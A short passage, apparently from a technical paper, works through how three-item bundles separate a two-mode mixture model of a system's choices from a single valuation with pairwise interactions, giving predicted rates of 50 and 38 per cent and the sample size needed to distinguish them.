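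Larger bundles are especially useful for this comparison. Suppose the system could also receive a third item worth +4 in one mode and −2 in the other. The mixture predicts that it would choose all three items over nothing 50 per cent of the time. A single valuation with an interaction of −0.37 for each pair fits the answers about single items and pairs equally well, but it predicts 38 per cent for all three. With 1,000 answers to each question, the difference between the predictions would be about three times its standard error.
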